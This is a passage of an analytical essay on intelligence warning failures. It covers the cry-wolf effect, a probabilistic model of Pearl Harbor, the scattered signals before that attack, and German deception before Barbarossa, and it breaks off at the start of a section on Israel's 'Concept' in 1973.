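False alarms may reduce people's response to later warnings, but the evidence is less clear than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Most of the measured evidence comes from weather warnings. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment on salting icy roads. Participants whose advice to salt was wrong 68 percent of the time, rather than the normal 64 percent, trusted the advice less and followed it less often, though the effect was moderate.

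Findings from outside the laboratory conflict. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared American tornado casualties with local false alarm rates. It found strong statistical evidence that a higher recent rate increased deaths and injuries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) used four surveys covering 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. The paper puts the share of tornado warnings in the United States that are false at 75 percent. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions did not correlate with the actual local rate.

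The casualty study has the advantage of measuring what happened to people rather than what they report, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties. The surveys are also less reassuring for governments than they seem. Households may keep responding because they don't know how often the warnings are wrong. A defence minister knows about every alert and has to pay for it. Israel mobilized at great expense in May 1973, and no war came. I expect the false-alarm effect to be stronger for ministers than for households, although the weather studies can't show this.

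One partial remedy is to be open about the odds. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that transparency from warning agencies can reduce scepticism and help people trust the message. If an analyst says the chance of attack is about 3 percent, which is above the threshold for an alert, the forecast won't look wrong when no attack comes, as a flat prediction of attack would. The minister can also see why he is paying for an alert that will probably prove false.

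### A model of the days before Pearl Harbor

Analysts also have to decide when to warn. Waiting brings more evidence but leaves less time to respond. *Wait and See* (2026) shows that, in a general version of this choice, it is best to wait until the probability of failure passes a threshold. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied similar reasoning to Pearl Harbor in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2016).

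They imagined an analyst in the US Navy's War Plans Division who decides every twelve hours, beginning on 27 November 1941, whether to warn of an attack by Japan's aircraft carriers. They used official documents to estimate the probabilities such an analyst would have given to possible targets, including 55 percent for Manila Bay in the Philippines and 6.2 percent for Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies. These two probabilities rose to 86 and 9.5 percent after the breakdown in diplomacy on 24 November and reports that Japan was forming two task forces.

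Next they divided the Pacific into large triangles and estimated how the carriers might move between them. Their evidence was radio silence. The Americans had last picked up signals that they attributed to the carriers on 26 November, when the ships seemed to be in Japanese home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell judged silence 80 percent likely in any half-day if the carriers were at home or on the open ocean, 50 percent if they were near the likely targets, and 20 percent if they were off China or around Japan's islands in the central Pacific. Silence was equally likely at home and on the open ocean, so it was not evidence for one over the other. But the longer it lasted, the less probable an approach to Manila Bay became. Naval intelligence concluded that the carriers were still at home.

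In the last part of their model, Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an unexpected attack on Oahu at 100,000 times the cost of an alert there, and assumed that the defenders needed two days to prepare. With these numbers, the best decision was to give an Oahu alert on 2 December, five days before the attack, even though the probability of an attack was tiny. Even on 6 December, the model gave only a 2.5 percent chance of an attack within a week.

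This shows well that the most likely target need not be the one that most deserves a warning, but it is weaker evidence that the method would have saved the fleet. The paper acknowledges that its costs rest on the authors' own sense of history and that the alert date is sensitive to them. If a loss is 100,000 times the cost of an alert, the threshold for acting is a 0.001 percent chance of attack, so almost any credible possibility would justify an alert. The model's projection from 27 November already favoured an Oahu alert at about the time one was eventually given, and the silence did not change that plan. The assumed costs therefore seem to have affected the timing of the alert more than the silence did.

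The model also leaves out the cry-wolf effect. In the model, war always comes eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. The analyst can also reach a single decision-maker who shares his preferences, whereas in 1941 the Army and Navy had separate chiefs. The analysis required about 14,000 probability assessments, although the authors generated most of them with rules of thumb.

### Where the arithmetic fails

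For most threats, nobody knows the base rate well. If attacks followed only 0.5 percent of buildups in the running example, the field hospitals would raise the probability to 1.5 percent, which is too low to justify an alert. An alert is worthwhile only if the base rate is above about 0.7 percent. Analysts can't distinguish 0.7 percent from 1 percent using the historical record, because even 300 comparable buildups would include, on average, about two attacks at the lower rate and three at the higher. Analysts would still argue over which buildups were comparable.

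The Pearl Harbor model has the same weakness, since its results depend on its starting probabilities. When Blum and Paté-Cornell started with equal probabilities for every target, the model's estimate of the chance of an attack on Manila Bay by 11 December fell from 71 to 16 percent. They point out that a model like theirs can apply an analyst's beliefs consistently but can't reveal that those beliefs are wrong.

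Testing the method on live crises doesn't reveal much either, because the status quo usually continues. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk compared Bayesian and conventional warning methods on a question from August 1969, whether the Soviet Union would attack China's nuclear facilities within a month. The Soviet Union didn't attack, so the case couldn't show whether either method would have warned of a real attack.

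An enemy can also change the likelihood ratio. If he learns that analysts watch for field hospitals, he can hide enough of them that analysts see them in only 30 percent of real preparations, down from 90. The sign is then equally common in real and harmless buildups, and its ratio falls from 3 to 1. Analysts who don't know this are worse off than if they had never looked. When they find no hospitals, they will lower their estimate from 1 percent to 0.14 percent, though the true probability hasn't changed. The enemy can get a similar result by setting up hospitals at every exercise, so that seeing them no longer helps analysts tell real preparations from harmless ones.

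Some events affect the enemy's decision instead of revealing it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba, presumably hoping to make a shipment less likely. Zlotnick notes that an analyst who applied Bayes' rule mechanically might take these warnings as a sign that missiles were coming, since a president is more likely to give them if he fears a shipment.

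Finally, the method can't raise the probability of an event that nobody has put on the list. Such an event has a starting probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. Blum and Paté-Cornell based their list of Japanese objectives on an Army analysis from July 1941, which did not mention Hawaii. They added Oahu themselves, partly because other reports had warned that Japan might act "unpredictably". An analyst who had kept to the Army's list could have updated his estimates every twelve hours until the attack without considering Pearl Harbor.

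## Signals scattered and outnumbered at Pearl Harbor

The Army's list of Japanese objectives in July 1941 left out Hawaii, but the officers defending the islands had already considered an attack there. An air raid on Pearl Harbor had been a standard scenario in American fleet exercises since 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In February 1941 Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote to Washington that a surprise attack on the base was possible. In March the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii warned that a raid might come without any notice from American intelligence.

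The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes a message that Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, sent home early in 1941. Grew had heard a rumour that Japan was planning a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. The Navy passed this on to Kimmel but told him that it did not believe it. This was a fair response to third-hand gossip, especially as the Japanese naval staff did not accept the plan until September.

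By December the idea had faded. Kimmel, General Walter Short (the Army commander in Hawaii) and their senior staff all thought the chance of an air raid while the fleet was based there was "practically nil", according to official findings quoted in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. The evidence that might have changed their minds arrived in pieces and was spread among different people.

### The diplomatic messages

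From the second half of 1940, American codebreakers could read the messages that Tokyo exchanged with its embassies. They called this material MAGIC. About ten officials in Washington, including the secretaries of state, war and the navy, regularly received the translations (Parker, 1994, *Pearl Harbor Revisited*). Kimmel and Short were not among them. They had no equipment for decoding the messages themselves, and after July 1941 Washington sent them nothing directly from MAGIC, because Japan would change its codes if it learned that the Americans were reading them. The Navy sometimes sent Kimmel a paraphrase.

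Parker doubts that the full texts would have been much practical use to Kimmel, since they contained nothing about the Japanese fleet's movements. The NSA, the American codebreaking agency, notes that Japan's two ambassadors in Washington could not have revealed the plan because nobody had told them about it.

One set of messages did concern Hawaii. In late September Tokyo told its consul in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. On 15 November it asked for ship reports at least twice a week, at irregular times and with extra secrecy. The Americans translated this second message on 3 December.

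The grid now looks like preparation for bombing, but at the time it also looked like ordinary spying, because the Japanese were investigating naval installations in Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila too, and a grid would help a consul keep his reports short. The congressional inquiry could not conclude that the messages were a "bomb plot", but it still thought Washington should have sent them to Hawaii, according to *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study of the inquiry by the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group. After the war, Japanese officers did not include the grid when they listed the information behind the attack.

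Washington told Kimmel that Japan had ordered its consulates to destroy their codes and secret papers. Most of the Army and Navy experts who later testified said that in December 1941 such an order meant war. But the order didn't show where the war would start, and consulates would have burned their papers before an attack on Malaya too. Moretti's essay *From Pearl Harbor to the Paris Attacks* adds that reports of code burning in Honolulu did not alarm the commanders because they had received similar reports earlier in the year and nothing had happened. This looks like the cry-wolf effect.

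On 6 December the FBI gave Army and Navy intelligence in Hawaii the transcript of a telephone call between somebody named Mori in Honolulu and a person in Japan who was interested in aircraft flights, searchlights and the number of ships in port. The two also talked about flowers, which American officers presumed was a code. The Navy wanted its linguists to study the call further, and Kimmel didn't see the transcript until after the attack. Short saw it that evening, but he and his intelligence chief thought the assistant who brought it was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". Meanwhile, nobody had yet translated a message in which Tokyo asked for the first time about certain defences of the fleet at Pearl Harbor.

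### The missing carriers

The Americans tried to track the attack force's six aircraft carriers by radio, but they could not read JN-25, the Japanese navy's main code. After a year of work they had recovered the meaning of only about a tenth of its code groups, mostly digits and stock phrases, according to *Catching the Fox Unaware* (Hanyok, 2008). They therefore relied on call signs, the volume of traffic and the direction of signals. A single listening station could determine a ship's direction but not its distance.

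In mid-November the Japanese navy secretly gave its carriers new call signs and shut down their transmitters. On the battleship *Hiei*, which was sailing with the carriers, the communications officer put the transmitter key in a box and used the box as a pillow. The navy also sent some of the ships' regular radio operators to bases in Japan, where they transmitted meaningless messages under the old call signs. American listeners could recognize an operator by his touch on the Morse key, so when they heard a man they knew from the carrier *Akagi*, they assumed that the ship was near him. On 22 November a station in the Philippines placed *Akagi* at a port in southern Japan, when it was really at anchor in the Kuril Islands, far to the northeast.

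The fleet left the Kurils on 26 November. That day, analysts in Hawaii reported that at least one carrier was probably near the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific. Their colleagues in the Philippines could not confirm this and thought the carriers were still in home ports. Neither group suspected that the carriers were in the North Pacific. Americans also attributed signals to the carriers that day, and these are the carriers' last trace in the model of the days before the attack. The signals must have been false or wrongly identified, because the ships were not transmitting.

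On 1 December the Japanese navy changed its call signs again after only a month, although it had usually kept them for six months. The next day Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, stressed to him that they had no reliable information on four of the Japanese carriers. Kimmel accepted the estimate that the carriers were probably in home waters and did not tell Short that any were missing.

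His reading was reasonable, because ships in port have little need for long-range radio, and for decades the Japanese navy had practised keeping its main force near home until the Americans came to it. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet, had abandoned that strategy in January 1941, but American intelligence had not noticed.

Layton and Joseph Rochefort, who ran the radio intelligence unit in Hawaii, later insisted that the Japanese could not have fooled them with false traffic. Hanyok's comparison of the Japanese plan with the American bearings suggests that they were fooled. Parker, in *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, instead blames the shortage of codebreakers working on JN-25. In the autumn of 1941 the Americans intercepted coded naval messages that they did not decrypt until 1945 and 1946. These showed that the carriers were practising torpedo attacks on anchored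 capital ships, loading extra fuel on deck and learning to refuel at sea. The two explanations are compatible, because analysts who could not read the messages had to trust call signs and bearings, which the Japanese could fake.

Some writers claim that President Roosevelt knew about the attack and let it happen so that the United States could enter the war. One of them, Robert Stinnett, suggested that codebreakers had read some of the Japanese naval messages in 1941. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association replies that the dates of the decrypts are well established, and that Roosevelt had no assurance that Germany would declare war if Japan attacked. Hanyok rejects the related claim that the US Navy tracked the fleet across the Pacific by its transmissions, because the ships kept radio silence. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How the Japanese Did It* (2009) argues that such theories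 treat the Japanese as puppets, and that Japan's own preparations explain how the fleet arrived undetected.

### Better evidence for other targets

On 27 November Washington warned both commanders of war. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, told Kimmel to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days and to make a "defensive deployment". The possible targets he named were the Philippines, Thailand, Borneo and the Kra Peninsula, which leads down to Malaya. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, told Short to carry out reconnaissance and other measures without alarming civilians.

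Stark had good evidence for his list. Since July, Rochefort's unit had reported preparations for a Japanese advance to the south and watched ships and aircraft gather around Taiwan. On 6 December a Japanese invasion force was crossing the Gulf of Siam. These signs pointed to real attacks, which Japan launched at almost the same time as the one on Hawaii. Other reports that RAND's Wohlstetter examined pointed to the Panama Canal or to Siberia, where Japan might have joined Germany's war on the Soviet Union. An analyst could therefore explain nearly everything he saw without assuming an attack on Hawaii.

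The Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), a review of how the government had treated the two men, describes how they responded to the warning. They discussed it and concluded that the attack would come in the western Pacific. Kimmel took "defensive deployment" to mean continuing his existing patrols around Wake and Midway. Short thought Marshall had worded the order about reconnaissance badly, since the Navy had taken over long-range patrols earlier that year. He replied with his plans against sabotage, and apparently nobody in the War Department noticed that he had not mentioned reconnaissance. His anti-aircraft ammunition was some distance from the guns, a minor problem if the threat was sabotage but a serious one in an air raid.

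The commanders in Hawaii and officials in Washington also relied on precautions that others were not taking. Short assumed that Kimmel's aircraft were searching far out to sea, and Kimmel assumed that Short's radar, guns and fighters would be on alert. Both expected Washington to tell them if Hawaii became a target. Officials in Washington thought their warning had made both men more vigilant, and did not check.

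American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't win. But the United States had cut off oil sales to Japan, which bought most of its oil from America, and Japanese leaders were willing to take risks that looked foolish from Washington. Moretti cites the historian David Kahn's view that racism also led officials to underrate Japanese abilities. Kimmel was also convinced that torpedoes dropped from aircraft would not run in Pearl Harbor's shallow water, but the Japanese had modified theirs so that they would.

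The fleet's presence may have made the Americans feel safer than they were. They had put it in Hawaii partly to deter Japan, but as the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". He also remarked that if the raid was a long shot for Japan, so was the war (reprinted with much of the foreword in SKMurphy 2018, a business blog).

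### The last morning

At about noon in Washington on 7 December, or 6:30 a.m. in Honolulu, Marshall sent another warning that relations with Japan were about to break. It reached Short after the attack.

At about 6:45 the destroyer USS *Ward* attacked a submarine near the entrance to Pearl Harbor. The first bombs fell at 7:55, so the Navy had more than an hour's notice of hostile activity at the harbor. But ships had made many false submarine reports before, and Kimmel was waiting for confirmation when the raid began.

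Just after 7:00 an Army radar crew detected a large group of aircraft approaching from more than 130 miles away. The officer who took their call knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. He had not heard about the submarine, and nobody told the Navy about the aircraft. Each report had a believable innocent explanation, but the two explanations were unrelated, and both would have had to be true at once. An officer with both reports would therefore have had much stronger evidence of an attack than either report provided alone.

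Even this short notice could have helped. Moving the fleet to sea would have taken several hours, but crews could have manned guns and launched fighters in less time. The ships' guns were firing within five minutes of the attack, while the Army's batteries missed the first wave completely and only four of its fighters got into the air.

### Were the signals buried or missing?

Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had enough relevant evidence but could not pick it out from a much larger amount of noise. People notice what fits their expectations, and most of the evidence fitted an attack to the south. As Schelling wrote, "We just expected wrong." Secrecy and rivalry between the services kept the rest of the evidence scattered, and earlier false alarms had made everyone less sensitive to warnings. Wohlstetter added that analysts are reluctant to predict boldly because the moves they observe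 can nearly always be reversed. On this view, the failure was ordinary, and competent people could easily repeat it.

Kahn (1991), in *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor*, disagreed, arguing in Moretti's summary that Japan had guarded the plan so carefully that even the many decoded messages contained no evidence of it. Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, also challenges the idea that important warnings get lost in noise, and argues that defenders usually need more precise intelligence and leaders willing to act on it. If Kahn and Dahl are right, the Americans needed better collection, and combining the intelligence they already had would not have helped much.

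The evidence can be sorted by whether it pointed to Hawaii and who had it in time.

| Evidence | Did it point to Hawaii? | Who had it before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grew's rumour | Yes, by name, but from a poor source | Washington and Kimmel |
| The grid of ship berths | Yes, but it could be routine spying | Washington |
| Orders to destroy codes | No | Washington and Kimmel |
| The war warning | No, it named places farther west | Washington and both commanders |
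| The missing carriers | No | Kimmel, but not Short |
| The Mori telephone call | Yes, but its meaning was unclear | Short, but not Kimmel |
| Torpedo and refuelling practice | Only by inference | Nobody |
| The submarine | Yes | The Navy in Hawaii, for about an hour |
| The radar contact | Yes | The Army in Hawaii, for about 50 minutes |

Until the last morning, nobody had evidence that was both reliable and specific to Hawaii, which supports Kahn and Dahl. Someone with everything in the top six rows would have had good reason to worry about Hawaii, but better evidence for an attack on the Philippines. More skilful analysis of MAGIC could not have revealed the plan, because Japan's diplomats did not know it.

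However, the gaps in collection came partly from the expectations that Wohlstetter describes. The Navy had 53 officer codebreakers in Washington, who spent much of their effort on diplomatic messages, and only 21 in Hawaii and the Philippines. Kimmel's patrol aircraft searched to the southwest, and the Japanese knew this because they tracked the aircraft's radio signals. Even if the Navy had read the Japanese naval messages, analysts would have had to infer the target, because none of the messages Parker describes names Pearl Harbor. They would have had to ask where capital ships lay at anchor so far from Japan that the attackers would need to refuel at sea. Pearl Harbor was the obvious answer, and Parker thinks analysts might have found it, though he already knew the target when he read the messages.

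A lack of intelligence does not easily explain why Hawaii's defenders failed to act in time on the submarine and radar contacts, which were precise and which they had made themselves. Dahl's theory allows for this because it also requires receptive leaders, though reviewers differ on how he applies it. One, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports that he blames both a lack of tactical intelligence and a poor response to the intelligence available. Another, writing for Air University, understands him to say that the information was available before Pearl Harbor, as it was before the American victory at Midway six months later, and that the main difference was the commanders.

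Kimmel and Short could have prepared for an attack without predicting this one. The Department of Defense concluded that they had enough intelligence to justify more vigilance, since both knew war was imminent and Japan favoured surprise attacks, and Kimmel also knew Japan's carriers were missing. He had too few aircraft to search in every direction for long, but he could have posted cruisers and destroyers as lookouts. The department accepted that even with better choices, the commanders might not have found the Japanese fleet or prevented the attack, which killed 2,403 Americans, but it thought they could have made the disaster less severe.

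## How deception gave Stalin a harmless explanation for the German buildup

Germany could not hide its army the way Japan hid the carriers that crossed an empty ocean to Hawaii in radio silence. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 in Operation Barbarossa, some three million men attacked on a front of nearly 2,000 miles, according to Mallinson (2021). They had been gathering in eastern Europe for about a year, although the two countries had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939 and were still trading with each other.

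Soviet generals knew about the German buildup. In a plan dated 15 May 1941, Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, estimated that Germany had about 120 divisions on the border and warned that they could attack by surprise. He proposed striking them first, according to Military Review's *About "Zhukov's Plan" of May 15, 1941*. Stalin did not order the strike, and when Germany attacked five weeks later, the surprise was almost total. By the time Moscow issued its first order to counterattack, the Germans held every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern Carpathians and were capturing Soviet soldiers in their barracks, according to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of a US Army history.

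### The warnings

Two Germans who opposed Hitler, Harro Schulze-Boysen in the air ministry and Arvid Harnack in the economics ministry, were passing information to Soviet intelligence in Berlin. In Tokyo, Richard Sorge, a German journalist who spied for the Soviet military, heard about the invasion plans through the German embassy. Churchill and Roosevelt tried to warn Stalin. German aircraft flew reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian archive list, includes a 20 June report on border violations over the previous ten days. On 21 June a German soldier named Alfred Liskov crossed the border and said the invasion would begin within hours. Moscow sent its border troops an alert at midnight, which was too late, according to BooksDirect's *Codeword Barbarossa*, a summary of a book by the deception scholar Barton Whaley.

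Writers often put the number of warnings at 87. In *What Stalin Knew*, a review of a book by David Murphy, CIA historian Steury (2006) gives this as "one count" of the separate, credible warnings that reached Stalin in 1940 and 1941, but does not say who counted them or how. Whaley's method in *Stratagem* (1969) is clearer. He relied on open sources because he finished his research shortly before Britain and the United States began to open their secret wartime files. He listed the sources on warnings separately from those on surprise and deception so that he would not overlook any of the three.

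A long list of warnings can make the evidence look stronger than it was, because several reports might come from one conversation in Berlin. The analysts who replayed the Cuban missile crisis counted events rather than reports for this reason. Kirill Anderson points out in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, an interview by Martina Carr, that the warnings also gave different dates and that Soviet agencies sometimes contradicted each other. Global Village Space credits Sorge with reporting on 15 May that the attack would come between 20 and 22 June. But in a message from the same month, described in Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups*, he thought war might begin by the end of May.

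Some of the wrong dates had been reasonable when the agents reported them. Hitler's original directive called for preparations to be complete by 15 May, and he later postponed the attack. Stalin did not know this, so each date that passed without an attack gave him another reason to distrust the people who had reported it.

### The German cover stories

Since the Germans could not conceal the troops, they spread explanations for them. One was that the army was preparing to invade Britain and had moved east to get out of range of British bombers. *Deception and Surprise in Operation Barbarossa* describes the sham invasions of Britain, code-named Haifisch and Harpune, that the Germans prepared to support this story. Murphy reprints two letters, supposedly from Hitler to Stalin, that give the same explanation and promise on Hitler's "honor as a head of state" that Germany would not attack. Murphy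 found the letters in published Russian sources, and Steury notes that some may question whether they are genuine.

Another story was that the German troops were there to guard against a Soviet attack. This was easy to believe because the Red Army was also massing near the border, so each side could cite the other's divisions as the reason for its own.

The Germans' most useful story was that Hitler wanted to frighten the Soviet Union into making concessions. Weapons and Warfare describes how they used it to explain the troops they could not hide. The story also implied that Hitler would make demands before using force, so Stalin could expect an ultimatum and time to negotiate. Stalin had reason to want this to be true, since he doubted that the Red Army could beat the Germans. He was also convinced that Hitler would not start a war in the east before dealing with Britain.

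Expecting an ultimatum made its absence look reassuring, when it should gradually have become alarming. Suppose that on 1 June an analyst thought Hitler was equally likely to be planning a surprise attack or extortion, and that if he were planning extortion, he would have a 20 percent chance of presenting his demands in any given week. The chance of three weeks of silence would then be 0.8³, or about 51 percent, if he planned extortion, and 100 percent if he planned a surprise attack. By Bayes' rule, that silence should have raised the probability of a surprise attack from 50 to about 66 percent. Anyone sure that an ultimatum had to come first would instead have concluded that there was still time.

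### Two kinds of deception

Wohlstetter's theory of signals and noise does not quite fit this case. At Pearl Harbor, most of the noise was real evidence of other things Japan was doing. The Germans, however, fabricated much of the misleading evidence with Stalin's beliefs in mind. Whaley warned that an analyst who uses Wohlstetter's model invites manipulation, because he will blame ambiguous evidence without seeing that an enemy made it ambiguous.

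Whaley's alternative starts with the number of options a victim thinks plausible. If he sees only one, he will prepare for it. If he sees two and has no reason to prefer either, he has an even chance of preparing for the wrong one. Each further option helps the attacker less. Whaley estimates that going from three options to nine takes at least three times as much work, and it lowers the victim's chance of guessing correctly from 33 to 11 percent.

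Deception that only adds possible explanations, which people who study deception call ambiguity-increasing, leaves the victim confused but still able to decide to defend himself. A leader who thinks that invasion, extortion, an exercise and a feint are equally likely gives invasion a 25 percent chance, which is often high enough to justify mobilizing. Whaley thought that the best deception is the kind called misleading, which makes the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". If the same leader is misled into being 95 percent sure that he faces extortion, he gives invasion at most a 5 percent chance.

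A good deception has to explain the evidence that the victim will see anyway. The Prussian military theorist Clausewitz thought that strategic surprise seldom succeeds, because large operations are slow and visible. Whaley replied that a deceiver can use the visible signs by supplying a false story that fits them, as the Germans did.

| What Moscow saw or heard | The harmless explanation |
|---|---|
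| Divisions massing on the border | Pressure for concessions, or cover for the invasion of Britain |
| German aircraft over Soviet territory | More pressure, or an attempt to provoke an incident |
| Warnings from London | Britain wants the Soviet Union to fight Germany |
| Agents reporting a decision to attack | Germany is spreading rumours to strengthen its bluff |
| No ultimatum | There is still time to negotiate |

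People who believed the extortion story had little reason to change their minds when they heard of ten more German divisions, because Hitler would need those divisions for a convincing bluff as well as for an attack. Even a hundred such reports would not have persuaded them that he planned to attack. Observers faced the same difficulty before the wars in Kuwait and Ukraine, when they took the buildups for bluffs.

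Barbarossa does not fit Whaley's ideal perfectly, because the Germans told several stories, and the conflicting reports probably added to the confusion in Moscow as well as misleading Stalin. But Whaley also argued that a spare story is useful because the victim may not notice or believe the main one. In 1941, anyone who doubted that Hitler would invade Britain could still believe that the buildup was meant for extortion.

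He also concluded that deception nearly always works, however skilled the victim is. The British were masters of deception, yet for more than a year after Hitler cancelled his plan to invade Britain, they still believed he might do it. Whaley's claim is probably too strong, because his rule of thumb was to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, which tends to miss deceptions that failed and surprised nobody.

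### Telling Stalin what he believed

Stalin's officers knew what he thought and what had happened to their predecessors. Pavel Fitin, who ran the foreign intelligence service, wrote in a memoir published in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015) that Moscow recalled almost all of its intelligence chiefs abroad in 1938 and 1939, and that many fell victim to repression. The party sent in about 800 educated members to rebuild the service. The purge therefore removed much of the experience needed to judge reports and gave the newcomers a strong reason to be careful about what they said.

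The best-known example is a report that General Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, submitted on 20 March 1941. It set out several ways in which Germany might attack, including one close to the real plan, with thrusts towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most likely attack only after it had defeated Britain or made peace with it, and that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation from British or even German intelligence. The facts in the report supported a warning, but its conclusion matched what Stalin already believed. According to an account on Weapons and Warfare, Golikov either shared Stalin's view or pandered to it. It is hard to know which, and it would have been hard for Stalin to know too.

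Any feared leader faces this problem. If an officer would write a reassuring report whether or not an attack was coming, the report is not evidence that the country is safe. But the leader may take it as independent confirmation of his own opinion. There is a similar question about whether pressure, though much milder, influenced the American estimate on Iraq in 2002.

Golikov also held back or altered reports that contradicted Stalin, according to Steury, and he prospered. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and was shot in October 1941. Proskurov's honesty may not have been the only reason for his downfall, because he had also quarrelled with the defence commissar, Marshal Semyon Timoshenko, and the official reason for his dismissal was poor intelligence work during the war with Finland. Still, other officers could easily have concluded from the two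 careers that it was dangerous to contradict Stalin.

Like Golikov, Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, attached a reassuring conclusion to accurate facts. On 2 June he gave Stalin a detailed description of the German deployments. Anderson (2000), in a review of Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*, quotes Beria's conclusion that if Germany did want war, it would probably reach an agreement with Britain first.

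Some officers did pass on plain warnings. According to Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*, General Tupikov, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin, reported in April that Germany and the Soviet Union would certainly be at war before the end of the year. On 16 June Fitin received a message from Berlin that an attack was close, and Stalin called him in to discuss it. The written version quoted Schulze-Boysen, a source in the German air force, as saying that Germany had finished its preparations and could strike at any time. Stalin wrote on it, with an obscenity, that the minister for state security could send his "source" back to his mother, because the man was a "disinformer".

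### A reasoned wager or a refusal to see

Historians still disagree about whether Stalin's reading of the buildup was reasonable. Murphy, a former CIA officer, argued that Stalin knew practically everything for months before the attack and rejected it, according to Publishers Weekly's *What Stalin Knew*. Gorodetsky, an Israeli historian, thought the intelligence was far more ambiguous and that Stalin was rationally trying to avoid or delay a war he was not ready to fight.

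Gorodetsky argues persuasively that after Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland in May 1941, the British deliberately played on Soviet fears that Britain and Germany would make peace. Stalin was therefore right to think that London was trying to manipulate him, even though its warnings of a German attack were true. If he thought Britain would send such warnings whether or not they were true, they gave him no evidence that an attack was coming, and if he thought they were part of a plot to drag him into war, each new one made him more suspicious.

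Stalin also feared that mobilizing might provoke the attack he wanted to avoid. In the formula for the warning threshold, this fear raises the expected harm from an alert. If he thought that harm was half the loss from a surprise attack, he would have needed to believe an attack was more likely than not before ordering an alert. He could therefore have taken the warnings seriously and still decided to wait.

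Murphy's case is weaker for the early months than for the last few weeks. Steury, who largely agrees with him, thinks he accepts too many reports as warnings, including reports of German troop movements in July 1940 that may have had nothing to do with an invasion. In a master's thesis, *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, Czak (2014) drew on reports from all three Soviet services and found that they were muddled and conflicting, and that the picture became clear only by the beginning of June. Even then, Stalin was not convinced. Mallinson writes that when Stalin's staff woke him with news of the invasion, he insisted that it must be sabre-rattling by German generals and took hours to accept that Hitler had ordered it.

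The two accounts differ on whether better evidence would have helped. If Stalin was making a reasoned wager, more counts of divisions would not have changed his mind, but evidence that Hitler would have had no reason to produce for a bluff might have, such as secret orders showing that the ultimatum story was false. Codebreaking might have supplied such orders without requiring Stalin to trust an informer. The historian Jonathan Haslam, in an article from the University of Cambridge, blames Soviet technological backwardness in codes and ciphers, as well as repression, for leaving Stalin unprepared. If Murphy is right, even intercepted orders would probably not have convinced Stalin, because he would have called them disinformation too.

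The wager seems to better explain Stalin's behavior in the spring, and the refusal his behavior in June. Gorodetsky himself does not excuse Stalin for clinging to his hopes after the attack had begun, or for terrifying the people who reported to him. The midnight alert suggests that very specific evidence could still have some effect, even if Stalin did not fully believe it.

Czak thinks that by June it was probably too late for the Soviet Union to react without Germany noticing, even if Stalin had believed the warnings. Gorodetsky doubts that Stalin had any safe alternative, even in hindsight. Anderson replies that Stalin had more options, since some of his trouble with Britain came from the Soviet demand that Britain recognize the annexation of the Baltic states. Repairing that relationship would have taken months, but dispersing aircraft and moving soldiers out of their barracks takes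 only days, so even a warning that Stalin believed in mid-June could have reduced the losses on the first morning of the invasion.

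## How a fixed belief absorbed the evidence in Israel in 1973 and 2023

Israeli analysts in 1973 risked little more than their careers by dissenting, whereas Stalin's intelligence officers could lose their lives for contradicting him. Israel also had an agent close to the Egyptian president. Yet its military intelligence still thought war unlikely a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Israel's intelligence services spent much of the next fifty years studying the failure, but Israel was again taken by surprise when Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked on 7 October 2023.

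### The Concept

Israelis later gave the name "the Concept" to two assumptions that military intelligence had held for several years:

1. Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep into Israel. It needed long-range aircraft to attack Israel's air force at its bases, and Scud missiles to deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities.
2. Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

If both were true, there would be no war on either front until Egypt had the aircraft and missiles, so analysts only had to watch for those.

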